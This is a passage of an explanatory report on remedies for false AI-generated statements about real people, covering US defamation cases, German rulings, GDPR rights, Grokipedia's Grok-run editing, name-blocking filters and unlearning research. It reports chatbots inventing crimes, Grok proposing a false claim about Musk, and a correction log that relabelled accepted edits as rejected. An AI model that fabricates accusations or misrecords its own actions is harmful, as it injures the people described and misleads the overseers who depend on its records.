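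Warnings may also affect whether a company is at fault. The Georgia court treated OpenAI's warnings as evidence that the company had been careful. That seems fair for an error nobody could have foreseen, but a warning is a poor substitute for correcting a statement the company knows to be false.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites and other online services from liability for what other people post. A court may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". If somebody posts on a forum that Keene is a murderer, Keene can sue the person who wrote the post, but not the forum for hosting it or Google for linking to it.

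The protection does not cover content that the service created, even in part. *Can AI Libel You?*, by the law professors Volokh and Bambauer, concludes that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. When ChatGPT wrote that Gottlieb was suing Walters for embezzlement, no one else had provided that sentence.

A company could argue that its model only rearranges other people's text in response to a user's question. It could cite *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), in which a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google from liability for an ordinary search result. The result's extract put Colin O'Kroley's name close to the words "indecency with a child", which came from a different case listed on the same page. This affected O'Kroley much as Bing's summary affected Jeffery Battle, the businessman it confused with a convicted terrorist.

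But Google had copied every word of that extract from the page. Bing joined its statements about the two Battles with "However", which implied, without support from any source, that both were about the same man. The case for immunity seems strongest when an AI system quotes a page and identifies it, weaker when it paraphrases, and weakest when it adds a claim found on no page. The two most recent lawsuits on Volokh's list allege that an AI mischaracterised real material, so a court may have to decide how far a summary can depart from its source before it becomes the company's own statement.

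Companies have not tested the Section 230 defence much. The only statutes OpenAI cited in its *Walters* brief were Georgia's, and none of Google's three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's case involved Section 230. UTS reports that in Germany, where Section 230 does not apply, a court has held Google directly responsible for its summaries in a preliminary ruling.

### Liability after notice

Notifying the company could solve the plaintiff's hardest problem, which is showing that a person there knew about the false statement. Volokh writes that if Google kept publishing false claims about Starbuck after its executives and lawyers knew of them, as Starbuck alleges, that might be enough for actual malice. Adams accepted that this was possible, since the notices might have identified the same 22 statements and reached the people responsible, who could have acted but did nothing.

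Each of those steps could fail once there is evidence. Adams had not seen the notices and did not know which statements they covered. If the notice of 12 August complained only about accusations of sexual assault, Google had no direct notice from it about the shooting that its AI described in October. Starbuck would then have to argue that a company is reckless if it knows its system keeps inventing crimes for a particular man and still lets the system describe him. That argument is reasonable, since the company no longer has grounds to trust the system's output about him. But it would extend liability well beyond cases where a company repeats a statement that somebody has already reported.

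Google also argued that its lawyers do not control the AI. Adams would not rule out that the lawyers share responsibility, because running such a system is a team effort. If courts came to require notice to the right engineer, few people could give it, since outsiders do not know who that is.

Another question is what the company could have done. Google complained that Starbuck had not explained how it should have fixed the problem. In *Walters*, OpenAI's expert stated that a developer cannot feasibly check the accuracy of every answer as the model writes it. That is a good defence for a first error but a weaker one once somebody has reported the error. Microsoft eventually blocked Bernklau's name in Copilot, which at least stopped the accusations. Courts will need technical evidence on whether a company can correct a description without blocking the person's name.

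The main objection to liability after notice is that a complaint may be false. A man convicted of fraud could send the same letter as Keene. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court refused to make online services liable after notice, partly because liability would give them an incentive to remove whatever anyone complained about, true or not. An AI company that received thousands of complaints might similarly find it cheaper to block names than to investigate, and the public would lose accurate information that its subjects wanted hidden.

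The actual malice standard reduces this danger, since a bare denial doesn't prove that the company knew a statement was false. A company that checks the complaint and honestly concludes that its summary was right has a good defence. Many invented accusations are also easy to check. Keene says that Google cited a Wikipedia article that did not support its claim, and an employee could have checked this by opening the article. A company would have little excuse after receiving a complaint that included the exact text, the date and evidence that the cited source was missing or did not support the statement. Such a complaint would also be hard to write about a true statement.

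Private individuals could benefit more from giving notice than Starbuck or Keene. They would have to show only that a careful company would have looked into the complaint, not that anyone there believed it. A specific complaint would also supply some of the evidence that Walters lacked, because it is easier to say how a reasonable publisher handles such a complaint than how it should build a language model. But notice comes too late to prevent earlier harm, and people who never learn of a false description can't give notice.

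### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving defamation. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). That list does not include false statements about people, although "safeguards" could cover them if read broadly. In 2023, however, the FTC asked OpenAI specifically about false and disparaging statements about real people.

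Consumer protection law is poorly suited to this problem because it mainly protects customers, and the person described may never have used the product. The FTC could act against a company that exaggerated its chatbot's accuracy, which would indirectly help the people the chatbot describes. Someone who lost a contract over a false summary would still have to sue for defamation to recover the money.

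## What can the person demand under European and other law?

In Germany, a court can order a company to stop publishing a false AI-written description even if the company was not at fault. People throughout the European Union can also demand corrections under data protection law. Organisations won the first German orders, but individuals have similar rights. The best-known data protection complaint, Arve Hjalmar Holmen's, was still with a regulator in October 2026.

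### Why a Munich court treated the summary as Google's own words

The two Munich publishing companies that Google's summaries had linked to fraud won most of their case on 28 May 2026 (file number 26 O 869/26). The ruling is a preliminary injunction, which a court can grant quickly on less than full proof. Foo dated the ruling 11 June in an early Reuters story of 12 June, *Google to appeal German court ruling assigning liability for AI Overviews*, but the judgment itself is dated 28 May. Google announced an appeal on 12 June, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026), and there appears to be no ruling on the appeal yet.

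The injunction forbids Google to repeat eight claims about the parent company and seven about its subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It is based on a rule of German civil law that anyone who directly causes an unlawful interference with another's rights must stop it, whether or not they were at fault. Those who only contribute to someone else's interference have narrower duties. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice put ordinary search engines in this group, so they only have to act after a specific complaint about an obvious violation.

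Google argued that its summaries belonged there too, because they only displayed other people's information. It said the publishers' complaint had not shown an obvious violation, since Google could not know whether the publishers had ties to the dubious companies.

LG München I disagreed, holding that the summary was "not a mere display of search results", as translated in PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The summary began with "Yes", which confirmed the suspicion in the search. It then listed features of the alleged scam under its own headings and advised readers what to do. Above all, no linked page connected the publishers with the dubious companies. The court held Google responsible for the result because Google had introduced the AI and alone had influence over its algorithms.

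The reasons for protecting search engines did not apply either. A search engine can't investigate every page that strangers put online, but Google can compare its own summary with the pages it is based on. People can also use the web without AI summaries. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, the publishers might have had nobody to sue, because the law firm cited in the summary had never written about them.

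*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but not the theory of liability. The theory is also not limited to invented claims. Some customers may really have complained that the publishers demanded money the customers had already paid. The court held that Google had adopted these complaints by rewording them, and that unverified reviews from unknown users did not show that the complaints were true. On that reasoning, Google could be liable for a summary that accurately reports a false accusation from an anonymous forum post.

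Google also argued that users know AI-generated information is unreliable and can check the links (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). The court compared the summary to a newspaper's front page. A publisher is liable for a false headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The court added that a summary would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. The Georgia court in *Walters v. OpenAI* gave far more weight to warnings.

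### Free speech and the limits of the injunction

German law protects opinions more strongly than statements of fact. The court classed the statement that the publishers were "known for" dubious practices as an opinion because it mixed fact with judgement. As a company, Google could in principle invoke freedom of expression to defend it, but an algorithm had generated the opinion, so it did not express anyone's conviction and mainly served Google's business. The opinion also rested on the false claim that the publishers were connected with dubious companies. A customer who published a harsh opinion after a bad experience would have a stronger defence.

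The publishers lost on two points. The summary stated that they worked with a debt collection company. Because the court did not consider this damaging, they had to show that it was false, and their sworn statement did not mention it. They also objected to the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, but neither summary contained that claim. Readers might have inferred it, but the court would prohibit an implied claim only if the text practically forced readers to infer it as fact. Someone preparing a similar case should therefore deny each false statement separately under oath, and will find insinuations harder to stop.

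By the time of the judgment, Google was showing different text, but the court still saw a risk that the old claims would return. Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if they did, and nobody could be sure what the algorithms would produce.

The ruling leaves some doubt about whether the person must complain first. The court said a duty to check only after a complaint might be worth considering, but it did not have to decide because the publishers had complained. Their lawyers emailed Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They used the form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that the duty to check after a complaint may matter more to search companies than whose words the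 summary contains. This duty covers violations that are not obvious, so a company can't dismiss a complaint just because it would take some work to verify.

### Rulings from Berlin and Hamburg

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court reached a different result over the same Google feature. A perfume distributor objected that Google's AI answers listed cheaper imitations of its brands, known as "scent twins", and linked to their sellers. LG Berlin II (2026) rejected the claim. It held that Google did not steer the content of the answers and only provided the technical means for presenting other people's content.

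The Berlin case was about trademarks, so the distributor had to show that Google had used its brands in Google's own commercial communication, not that Google had made a false statement. *KI Flash* (2026), from another German law firm, SKW Schwarz, argues that the rulings need not conflict. The Berlin answers largely matched the search results and had a link for each statement, whereas the Munich summary added new claims.

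This explains most of the difference, but the courts still disagree about how much control Google has. The disagreement matters most when a summary accurately repeats a false claim from a source. Google could cite the Berlin reasoning in that case, but the reasoning would be little help if no source made the claim.

An earlier order concerned Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also posts on the social network X. On 6 August 2025, Grok answered a user with a list of German organisations it described as heavily dependent on state funding. Grok included Campact, a campaigning association, and stated that a high share of its money came from the federal government. Campact denies receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. According to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, it also lacks the tax privileges that German law gives some associations.

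LG Hamburg (2025) prohibited the claim on 23 September 2025 without a hearing (324 O 461/25). The claim was damaging in its context, so xAI had to show that it was true, but submitted nothing. The court did not accept that readers would discount the post because an AI wrote it. Grok describes its statements as based on facts, which would make users trust them more. xAI had also adopted the posts as its own by presenting them on its account.

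The Hamburg order is a weaker precedent than the Munich judgment because xAI did not contest the facts. Still, it shows that a person can quickly get an order against a single post that stays online. Campact could give the court the post's address, but a chatbot's private answer would be harder to prove.

### Claims by individuals in Canada, Ireland and Australia

Canadian defamation law may help the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac in his lawsuit against Google. In *Grant v. Torstar* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada said a claimant must prove that the words were damaging to their reputation, referred to them and reached at least one other person. A court then presumes that the words are false and caused harm, and the publisher has to prove a defence, such as truth. If MacIsaac proves his allegations, he could use a First Nation's cancellation of his concert to show that somebody read the AI-written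 summary. He would still have to persuade the court that Google published it.

In Ireland, the broadcaster Dave Fanning sued Microsoft and the news site BNN Breaking over a story about another broadcaster's trial for alleged sexual misconduct. The New York Times reported in 2024 that the story did not name the accused, but that an AI system had added Fanning's photograph. Microsoft's news portal, MSN, then republished the story. Checking only the text would have missed the error, because only the photograph linked Fanning to the story.

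The Australian mayor Brian Hood threatened to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's bribery claim. His lawyers sent the company a formal notice in March 2023, as Australian defamation law generally requires before a lawsuit. He later dropped the matter, so no court decided whether OpenAI was liable.

### When a false statement counts as personal data

The Munich publishers could not use the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) because they are companies, and it protects only living people. The GDPR also applies in Norway, where Holmen lives.

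The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The information doesn't have to be true. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that opinions and assessments can be personal data if their content, purpose or effect links them to someone. ChatGPT's story about Holmen used his full name and included details that resembled his real life.

*When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, which Jansen wrote with the lawyer Per Meyerdierks, says that an output's status under the GDPR depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. On this view, a crime story that a user requested might fall outside the GDPR even if the murderer shared Holmen's name, while an answer to "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" would fall within it. The distinction is sensible, but a reader who receives only a copy of the story may take it as fact.

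### Accuracy, correction and erasure

Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A company must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct data that are inaccurate for the purpose they are used for. A guess can therefore be acceptable in a clearly labelled prediction but not in a biography.

In 2024 a task force of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, considered ChatGPT. It concluded that developers' warnings to users about possible errors were useful but not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle, because users are likely to take the output as fact.

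Article 16 of the GDPR lets people have inaccurate data about them corrected and incomplete data completed. A doctor whose profile mentions a fraud charge but omits her acquittal could ask the company to add it. The company generally has one month to respond, with up to two more for complex cases. While the company checks a disputed statement, the person can demand under Article 18 that it restrict its use of the data.

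In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), the Court of Justice considered how much evidence a person needs when asking Google to remove links from search results. The person has to supply whatever evidence of manifest inaccuracy they can reasonably be expected to find, but does not need a court judgment first. Google does not have to investigate on its own. This is less generous to the person than the Munich ruling, which required Google to show that damaging claims were true. A court might not apply the *TU and RE* rule to an AI-written description, since Google wrote the summary but not the pages in its search results.

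A person can demand erasure under Article 17 of the GDPR in several situations, including when a company has no lawful basis for using the data. This right does not apply where the processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information. A politician could not use it to remove an accurate summary of a corruption conviction just because the summary was embarrassing. A company would have a much weaker free-expression argument for keeping an invented conviction, but it may not be technically able to delete one from a model.

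### Telling people that a company has their data

Article 14 partly helps people who don't know that a description exists. A company that gets someone's data from a source other than that person must identify itself and tell them what data it uses, why, where it got the data and what rights they have. It must do so within a month at most, or by the time it first discloses the data to someone else if that is earlier.

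The duty to inform people does not apply if doing so would be impossible or take "disproportionate effort". Under the GDPR, relevant factors include the number of people, the age of the data and any safeguards. A company relying on the exception must still protect people's interests, for example by publishing the information. Regulators can reject a company's claim that the exception applies, as Poland's did when it fined the data company Bisnode in 2019.

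A developer that trains a model on a large part of the web has a strong argument for not notifying the people named there, because it may have no contact details for most of them. The argument is weaker for a company that sells a profile of one named person, especially if the profile includes an email address.

Even a notice that fully complied with Article 14 would not help the person find many errors, because the company does not have to include the description itself. To see it, the person would have to request a copy of their data under Article 15. That copy might not include answers that a chatbot has yet to generate.

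### Journalism and academic writing

Article 85 requires EU countries to make exemptions from many of these duties where necessary for journalism and for academic, artistic or literary expression. Without such exemptions, a reporter investigating a minister might have to inform the minister and reveal where the information came from. The details of the exemptions differ between countries.

The exemptions depend on the purpose of the work, whoever does it. In *Buivids* (2019), the Court of Justice held that a man who was not a professional journalist might qualify when he posted a video of police officers online, but that not everything on the internet is journalism. Ars Technica's article about the programmer Scott Shambaugh would almost certainly count as journalism, even though it contained AI-generated quotations. An AI-written page of faculty profiles has a much weaker claim to be academic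 expression, because its main purpose is to serve as a directory.

Search companies will probably struggle to use the exemption. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court said that a web page's publisher might process data solely for journalistic purposes, but that a search engine did not appear to do so. A summary looks more like an article than a list of links does, but the Munich court's view that Google's summary expressed no one's conviction and mainly served Google's business would count against calling it journalism.

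### The complaints about Holmen and Whitebridge

Holmen's case is a good test of the accuracy principle because the error is serious and easy to disprove. He complained to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025 through the privacy organisation noyb, which asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the defamatory output and adjust its model. Jansen's article reports that Ireland's Data Protection Commission was handling the complaint by October 2026. No decision appears to be public.

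noyb's complaint about Whitebridge AI, a Lithuanian company that sells "reputation reports" on named people, concerns a more deliberate kind of description. According to noyb, Whitebridge did not answer two people's requests for their data. When noyb obtained the reports on them, it found false warnings about "sexual nudity" and "dangerous political content". noyb says that Whitebridge then demanded a qualified electronic signature, a certified digital equivalent of a handwritten one, before it would correct anything.

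noyb complained to the Lithuanian regulator in September 2025, and there too no decision appears to be public. If its account is right, this should be the easier case. A company may check that a person asking for a correction is who they claim to be if it has reasonable doubts, but the GDPR doesn't require a certified signature. Whitebridge also sells each report as a description of a particular person, so it can hardly argue that the output is fiction or that it did not intend to describe anyone.

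Both complaints show how slowly data protection law can work. noyb listed 408 of its 890 cases as pending in October 2026. Regulators also have more complaints to read because AI makes them easier to write. *KI-genererte klager presser Datatilsynet* (Mehammer, 2026) reports that nearly half of the complaints the Norwegian authority received in December 2025 were wholly or partly AI-generated. *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (Brennan, 2026) reports a similar surge in Ireland, where the commissioners ask people to "submit something short and to the point".

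False descriptions may not be the Irish regulator's main concern either. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. The chapter on AI technologies has sections on transparency, legal basis, objections, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy.

### Whether the model itself stores personal data

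OpenAI can stop a false answer without changing the model that produced it. Whether Holmen can demand more depends partly on whether the model itself contains his personal data.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a 2024 discussion paper that a language model does not store personal data. Training breaks text into fragments of words and then turns these into billions of numerical weights, none of which is a record about a particular person. On this view, people cannot demand that a model be corrected or erased, but they can still demand the correction or erasure of personal data in an AI system's inputs and outputs.

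The main objection is that models sometimes reproduce their training text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to output hundreds of passages from its training text word for word, some with names and contact details. If a company can get a person's address by asking a model the right question, it makes little practical difference that no single weight contains the address.

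The EDPB took a middle position in December 2024, in an opinion requested by the Irish regulator. It said that regulators have to assess each model separately, and that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of getting those data out, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant. This test is better than asking whether the weights look like a database, because it depends on what people can recover.

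Evidence that a model has memorised text does little to show that it stores a falsehood it invented. The name of Holmen's home town may have been in the training data, but presumably no document described him as a murderer. The model may have combined real details with a common kind of crime story as it answered. The false answer is still personal data, so Holmen can complain about it without proving that the model stores it. He needs to prove storage mainly if he wants OpenAI to alter the model.

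### Checking before publication

All these rights apply after somebody has written the text. In *Russmedia*, decided on 2 December 2025, the EU Court of Justice required one kind of publisher, online marketplaces, to check before publishing. An unknown person had posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace, using a woman's photographs and telephone number and falsely presenting her as offering sexual services. The marketplace removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it.

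The Court held that the marketplace shared responsibility for the personal data in its advertisements. Before publication, it must identify advertisements containing sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life, health or political opinions. It must then check whether the advertiser is the person described. If not, it must refuse to publish unless the advertiser can show that the person explicitly consented or that another exception applies. It must also take security measures against copying. The marketplace could not avoid these duties by relying on the EU's liability exemption for companies that host other people's content.

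Part of the judgment's reasoning seems to apply to AI-written text, although the case did not concern such text. The Court gave weight to the fact that the marketplace published the data for its own commercial purposes. An AI company that writes a profile has more control over the content than a marketplace has over a customer's advertisement. The Court also treated the advertisement as containing sensitive data even though it was false, so a company could not avoid the rules on sensitive data by showing that its AI had invented the claim.

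The required check is harder to apply to a chatbot. A marketplace can hold back a customer's advertisement until the customer proves their identity, but a chatbot has no advertiser to ask and writes its answer while the user waits. Requiring explicit consent for every sensitive statement would also stop a chatbot from stating a politician's party affiliation, unless another exception applied. The GDPR has an exception for data that people have clearly made public themselves, which would cover most politicians' affiliations but not an invented claim about a private person.

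*Russmedia* therefore applies most naturally to standing profiles and paid reports. Whitebridge could check a warning about nudity or political views before selling it, and those subjects fall within the categories the Court considered. The false murder conviction falls outside those categories because a separate article of the GDPR, also strict, covers criminal convictions. The Court did not decide whether that article requires a similar check.

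### Changes to the European rules

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 in its "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law. One change would narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal data for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. Others would make it easier for companies to develop and run AI systems on the basis of "legitimate interest", which does not require consent, and would allow some sensitive data to remain in training sets.

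The narrower definition of personal data could help a developer argue that its model's weights contain none, which would make demands to alter the model harder to win. It would not help a company whose output names the person. The changes on legitimate interest could also weaken demands for erasure that rely on unlawful training, but the person could still challenge an invented conviction as inaccurate.

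The member states were still negotiating in September 2026. In *AI*, a statement from that month, noyb says that a leaked proposal from Ireland, which held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council, would put AI companies' interest in profit above Europeans' fundamental rights. noyb campaigns against such changes, and the proposal may change before anyone adopts it.

The EU is imposing additional duties on ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). The Act's stricter tier mainly requires companies to assess and reduce risks across a whole service. These duties could lead OpenAI to improve how it handles complaints, but someone like Holmen would still rely on the GDPR or national law to get a particular statement corrected.

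### What a claimant must prove in Germany and the United States

The German column below describes an order to stop a damaging statement of fact, as in Munich and Hamburg. The American column describes a typical defamation lawsuit for money.

| | Germany | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault | Not required | Negligence for private individuals, actual malice for public figures |
| Truth | The company must show that the statement is true | The claimant generally must show that it is false |
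| Harm | No proof of financial loss | Proof of actual harm, unless the court can presume it |
| Result | An order to stop, with fines for violations | Damages |

If the radio host Mark Walters had sued OpenAI in Germany, the court could have granted an order without proof of negligence or harm. He would still have had to show a risk that OpenAI would repeat the accusation, and the court might have asked whether Frederick Riehl, who read the accusation and knew it was false, was a typical reader.

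German and American law are closer on compensation. A German claimant generally also has to prove fault to get it, and courts award it for injury to personality rights only in serious cases. Wolf River, the Minnesota solar company, could probably have stopped Google's summary faster in Germany, but recovering its lost income would have required more evidence than the Munich publishers needed.

A German order also has limited force in the United States. Under the SPEECH Act of 2010, American courts may not enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as much as American law does, or an American court would also have found the defendant liable. This matters more for a small American company that publishes AI-written profiles and has no assets in Europe than for Google, which does substantial business there.

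## Can a false description be corrected so that it stays corrected?

A company can usually stop a false statement from appearing in one place. Preventing it from reappearing is harder because it may come from a stored page, a retrieved source or the model itself, and correcting one doesn't correct the others. Editing a public page is the easiest correction, and changing the model is the hardest. Researchers have tested such model changes mostly on fictional people.

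### Editing a standing page

Whoever runs a site can replace a false sentence in minutes, and everyone who opens the page afterwards sees the new text. On most sites the person described has to persuade an editor to make the change, but on Grokipedia the AI model Grok decides whether to make it.

A logged-in reader highlights a passage, proposes a change and cites sources, and Grok approves or rejects the proposal. According to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), Grok accepted 70% of people's suggestions. At first, its median decision time was about three minutes. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) examined 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages and found that Grok had approved 76.5% of the factual ones before late April 2026.

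These rates don't show how often Grok was right, because some people ask for false or slanted changes. Neither analysis separates out living people, so the evidence about them comes from individual accounts. Charlie Savage got most of the false claims about him fixed, but Grok first treated his blog post as unreliable because he was the subject of the article, and later called it reliable for the same reason. TechYes reports that Grok rejected another suggestion as unnecessary, then accepted a similar one with different wording. Renée DiResta, who found false claims in her own entry, complains of dealing with a bot when "it's not really clear that it's listening" (DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*).

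Savage's experience suggests asking for one change at a time and citing a dated outside source. But if the wording of a request can change the outcome, someone who wants to remove an accurate mention of a conviction can also keep rewording the request until Grok makes the change.

Around 24 April 2026, Grokipedia stopped processing suggested edits and did not announce it. DiResta and Robertson submitted an easy one, that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June, and it stayed "in review". By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. The pause extended beyond readers' suggestions, since none of about 480 pages with archived copies from before and after that date had changed. Updates resumed in September, so someone who found an invented crime in their entry in May could have waited about four months for a decision.

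Grokipedia's record of past corrections is also unreliable. On 14 March it rewrote its articles on a large scale, and its log then relabelled many accepted suggestions as rejected because the passages they referred to had changed. Nine of ten early edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales now appear as rejected, although DiResta and Robertson found that the article seems to include them. Anyone who relied on the log to prove that Grok had accepted a correction could now find it listed as rejected.

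A corrected page can also acquire new errors. By early 2026 Grok itself was making more than three-quarters of the suggested edits, and it accepted about two-thirds of them. On 31 January it proposed adding to Elon Musk's entry that the Jeffrey Epstein files had never mentioned him, one day after the release of files that mentioned him several times. In November 2026, after updates had resumed, the journalist Bill Adair found two entries about himself, one of which mixed his career with that of a baseball coach with the same name.

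### Fixing the page that retrieval finds

If a search summary repeats a false claim from a web page, correcting the page removes the cause. The person described has to persuade the publisher to correct it, and the search system then has to fetch the page again. Google has a public tool for requesting an update when a page has changed, which can shorten the wait. Correcting the page has few side effects and helps every AI system that reads it.

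Correcting a source does not help people whose sources were already accurate. The pages about the two men named Battle needed no correction, and neither did Tina Winterlik's blog posts about the Cullen Commission. People like them can only add information, such as a page with their full name, occupation and middle initial, which might help a system distinguish them from a namesake. Describing what they do on that page is probably safer than denying a crime, because a denial puts their name next to the crime again. There is little evidence on how often such pages work.

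### Withholding a search summary

A search company can also stop showing summaries for particular searches. It could keep a list of these queries or apply a rule, such as showing no summary when a search combines a certain name with a word for a crime. People making a matching search would see only the ordinary results. Only the company can do this, but it can act quickly because it doesn't have to change the model.

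A rule that withholds summaries only for specific search terms misses other wordings. Google could have withheld its summary for searches combining the Munich publisher's name with *Betrugsmasche*, but a search with a different word for fraud might still have produced the accusation. A broader rule would cover more of these searches but also withhold accurate summaries, including warnings about companies that do defraud people.

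### Asking the company for a correction

Since 2023, OpenAI's privacy policy has let people request a correction by email or through an online portal if ChatGPT gives false information about them. OpenAI says in the policy that it may not be able to correct every error, but people can then ask it to remove their personal information from ChatGPT's answers. On the removal form, OpenAI asks for the prompts that produced the information. It weighs the request against the public's interest in having that information.

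Google has a feedback button for its search summaries and a separate form for legal complaints. Its "Results about you" tool mainly helps people remove search results that show their address, telephone number or other private details, and isn't designed to correct a false biography.

These companies don't appear to publish how many people ask them to correct AI-written answers, how many succeed or how often the errors return. Google publishes figures on European requests to remove links from its search results, so it could presumably count correction requests too. Most of the evidence so far comes from individual cases, with mixed results. Google quickly corrected its summaries about the *Sydney Morning Herald* designer but took three weeks to ask the Munich publishers for more information. The accusations against Martin Bernklau reappeared in Copilot's answers within days of being removed.

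These cases probably make the forms look less effective than they are, because someone whose error disappears after one email has little reason to contact a journalist or a lawyer.

### Blocking a name

If narrower measures fail, a company can stop its system from writing a person's name at all. A filter outside the model checks the text against a list of names and ends the answer when it finds a match. The company can add a name quickly, and the filter keeps working even if the model changes.

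In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT would not write "David Mayer". 404 Media reported that typing the name anywhere in a prompt produced an error message and ended the chat. So did asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" backwards. That request does not contain the name itself, so the filter was probably checking ChatGPT's answers.

The environmentalist David Mayer de Rothschild said he had not asked for the block, though many people suspected he had. ZME Science notes that ChatGPT would readily discuss him as "David de Rothschild". The filter matched a sequence of letters, whoever they referred to, so it missed this form of his name.

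OpenAI soon unblocked the name David Mayer, but other names still ended the chat, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. They included Brian Hood, the Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had linked to bribery, and Jonathan Turley, the law professor against whom it had invented an accusation of sexual harassment. OpenAI did not explain these blocks to The Independent, but it probably introduced at least some of them to stop false statements.

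Blocking a name in ChatGPT also harms people who never complained. Kowatek's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* gives the example of a teacher whose request for help sorting a class list would be refused entirely because the list includes a student named David Mayer. The article also notes that a website could add a blocked name to its text to keep ChatGPT from processing the page. The block can also hurt the person it protects, since people can't ask ChatGPT about a law professor's books if it can't write the professor's name.

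A filter could instead look for the name together with the accusation. That would work for Holmen, who has no connection with any murder, but not for Hood. An accurate account of how he exposed the payment of bribes contains both his name and the word "bribes". The company would need a system that could tell whether a sentence called him a culprit or a whistleblower. A second AI model could check this, but it would sometimes make mistakes.

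### Editing or unlearning a fact

Changing the model itself would leave everyone's name usable. In model editing, a developer alters selected weights so that the model gives a different answer about a particular fact. In unlearning, the developer usually trains the model further so that it stops giving certain information. Both methods require access to the weights, which for most popular chatbots only the developer has.

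Researchers often test unlearning on fictional people, because they can be sure what the model learned about them. For *FAME*, Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues (2025) invented 1,000 actors and film directors, each with 20 facts, in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. They trained two small Llama models on these biographies and tried five ways of making them forget either whole people or single facts. For comparison, they retrained each model without the information it was supposed to forget.

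The table gives some of their results for the smaller model, which has about a billion weights. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how closely the wording of its answers matches that of the correct answers.

| | Forgotten people | Other people | Forgotten facts | Other facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 79.5 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.1 |
| Retrained without the information | 29.2 | 86.3 | 31.3 | 83.6 |
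| Gradient ascent | 34.7 | 36.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| KL minimisation | 38.1 | 75.2 | 64.6 | 63.8 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.1 | 92.3 | 65.4 | 89.8 |

A model that was never trained on information about a person still scores about 29, because it can get words such as "was born on" right and the date wrong. Ideally, unlearning would lower the score for the forgotten information to about that level without affecting anything else.

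Gradient ascent trains the model to do badly on the answers it is meant to forget, but it also ruined the other answers. KL minimisation adds a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on everything else. It worked fairly well for forgetting whole people, but with single facts it lowered the scores for forgotten and other facts by about the same amount. Preference optimisation trains the model to reply that it doesn't know, which worked very well for whole people but much less well for single facts.

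The larger model, with about three billion weights, was more stable, but no method brought its score for forgotten single facts below 39.2, while retraining brought it down to 29.6. This is discouraging for the people described, who usually want to correct one fact and keep the rest of their biography. All five methods were, however, at least three times as fast as retraining.

### When forgetting produces another false answer

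Unlearning can succeed by researchers' standards and still leave a false description. In *FAME*, the fictional Monica Hughes was born on 21 March 1987. After unlearning by KL minimisation, the model gave her birthday as 18 January 1987, and *FAME* counts answers like this as successful unlearning. A wrong date is a good result for someone who wants her birthday kept private, but it adds a new error to a biography meant to be accurate.

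The same thing happens to other facts. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) includes a test person, Susan Ashley, who worked as a pilot. After unlearning, a Llama 3.1 model called her an accountant. It also gave the wrong birth date for Rick Thomas, whose details it was supposed to keep.

If a model refuses to answer questions about a person, it doesn't replace one false description with another. Savelli and colleagues object that a distinctive refusal reveals that the model once had information about the person. That matters if the information was secret, but Holmen would presumably prefer a refusal that raises suspicion to another false claim that he committed a crime.

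His case also shows a limit of these experiments, which remove facts that researchers put into a model. OpenAI may have no false document about Holmen whose effects it could remove from its model. It could train the model to decline questions about him or answer them accurately, but would then have to check whether the model still invented crimes when someone worded the question differently.

### Other wordings, other languages and further training

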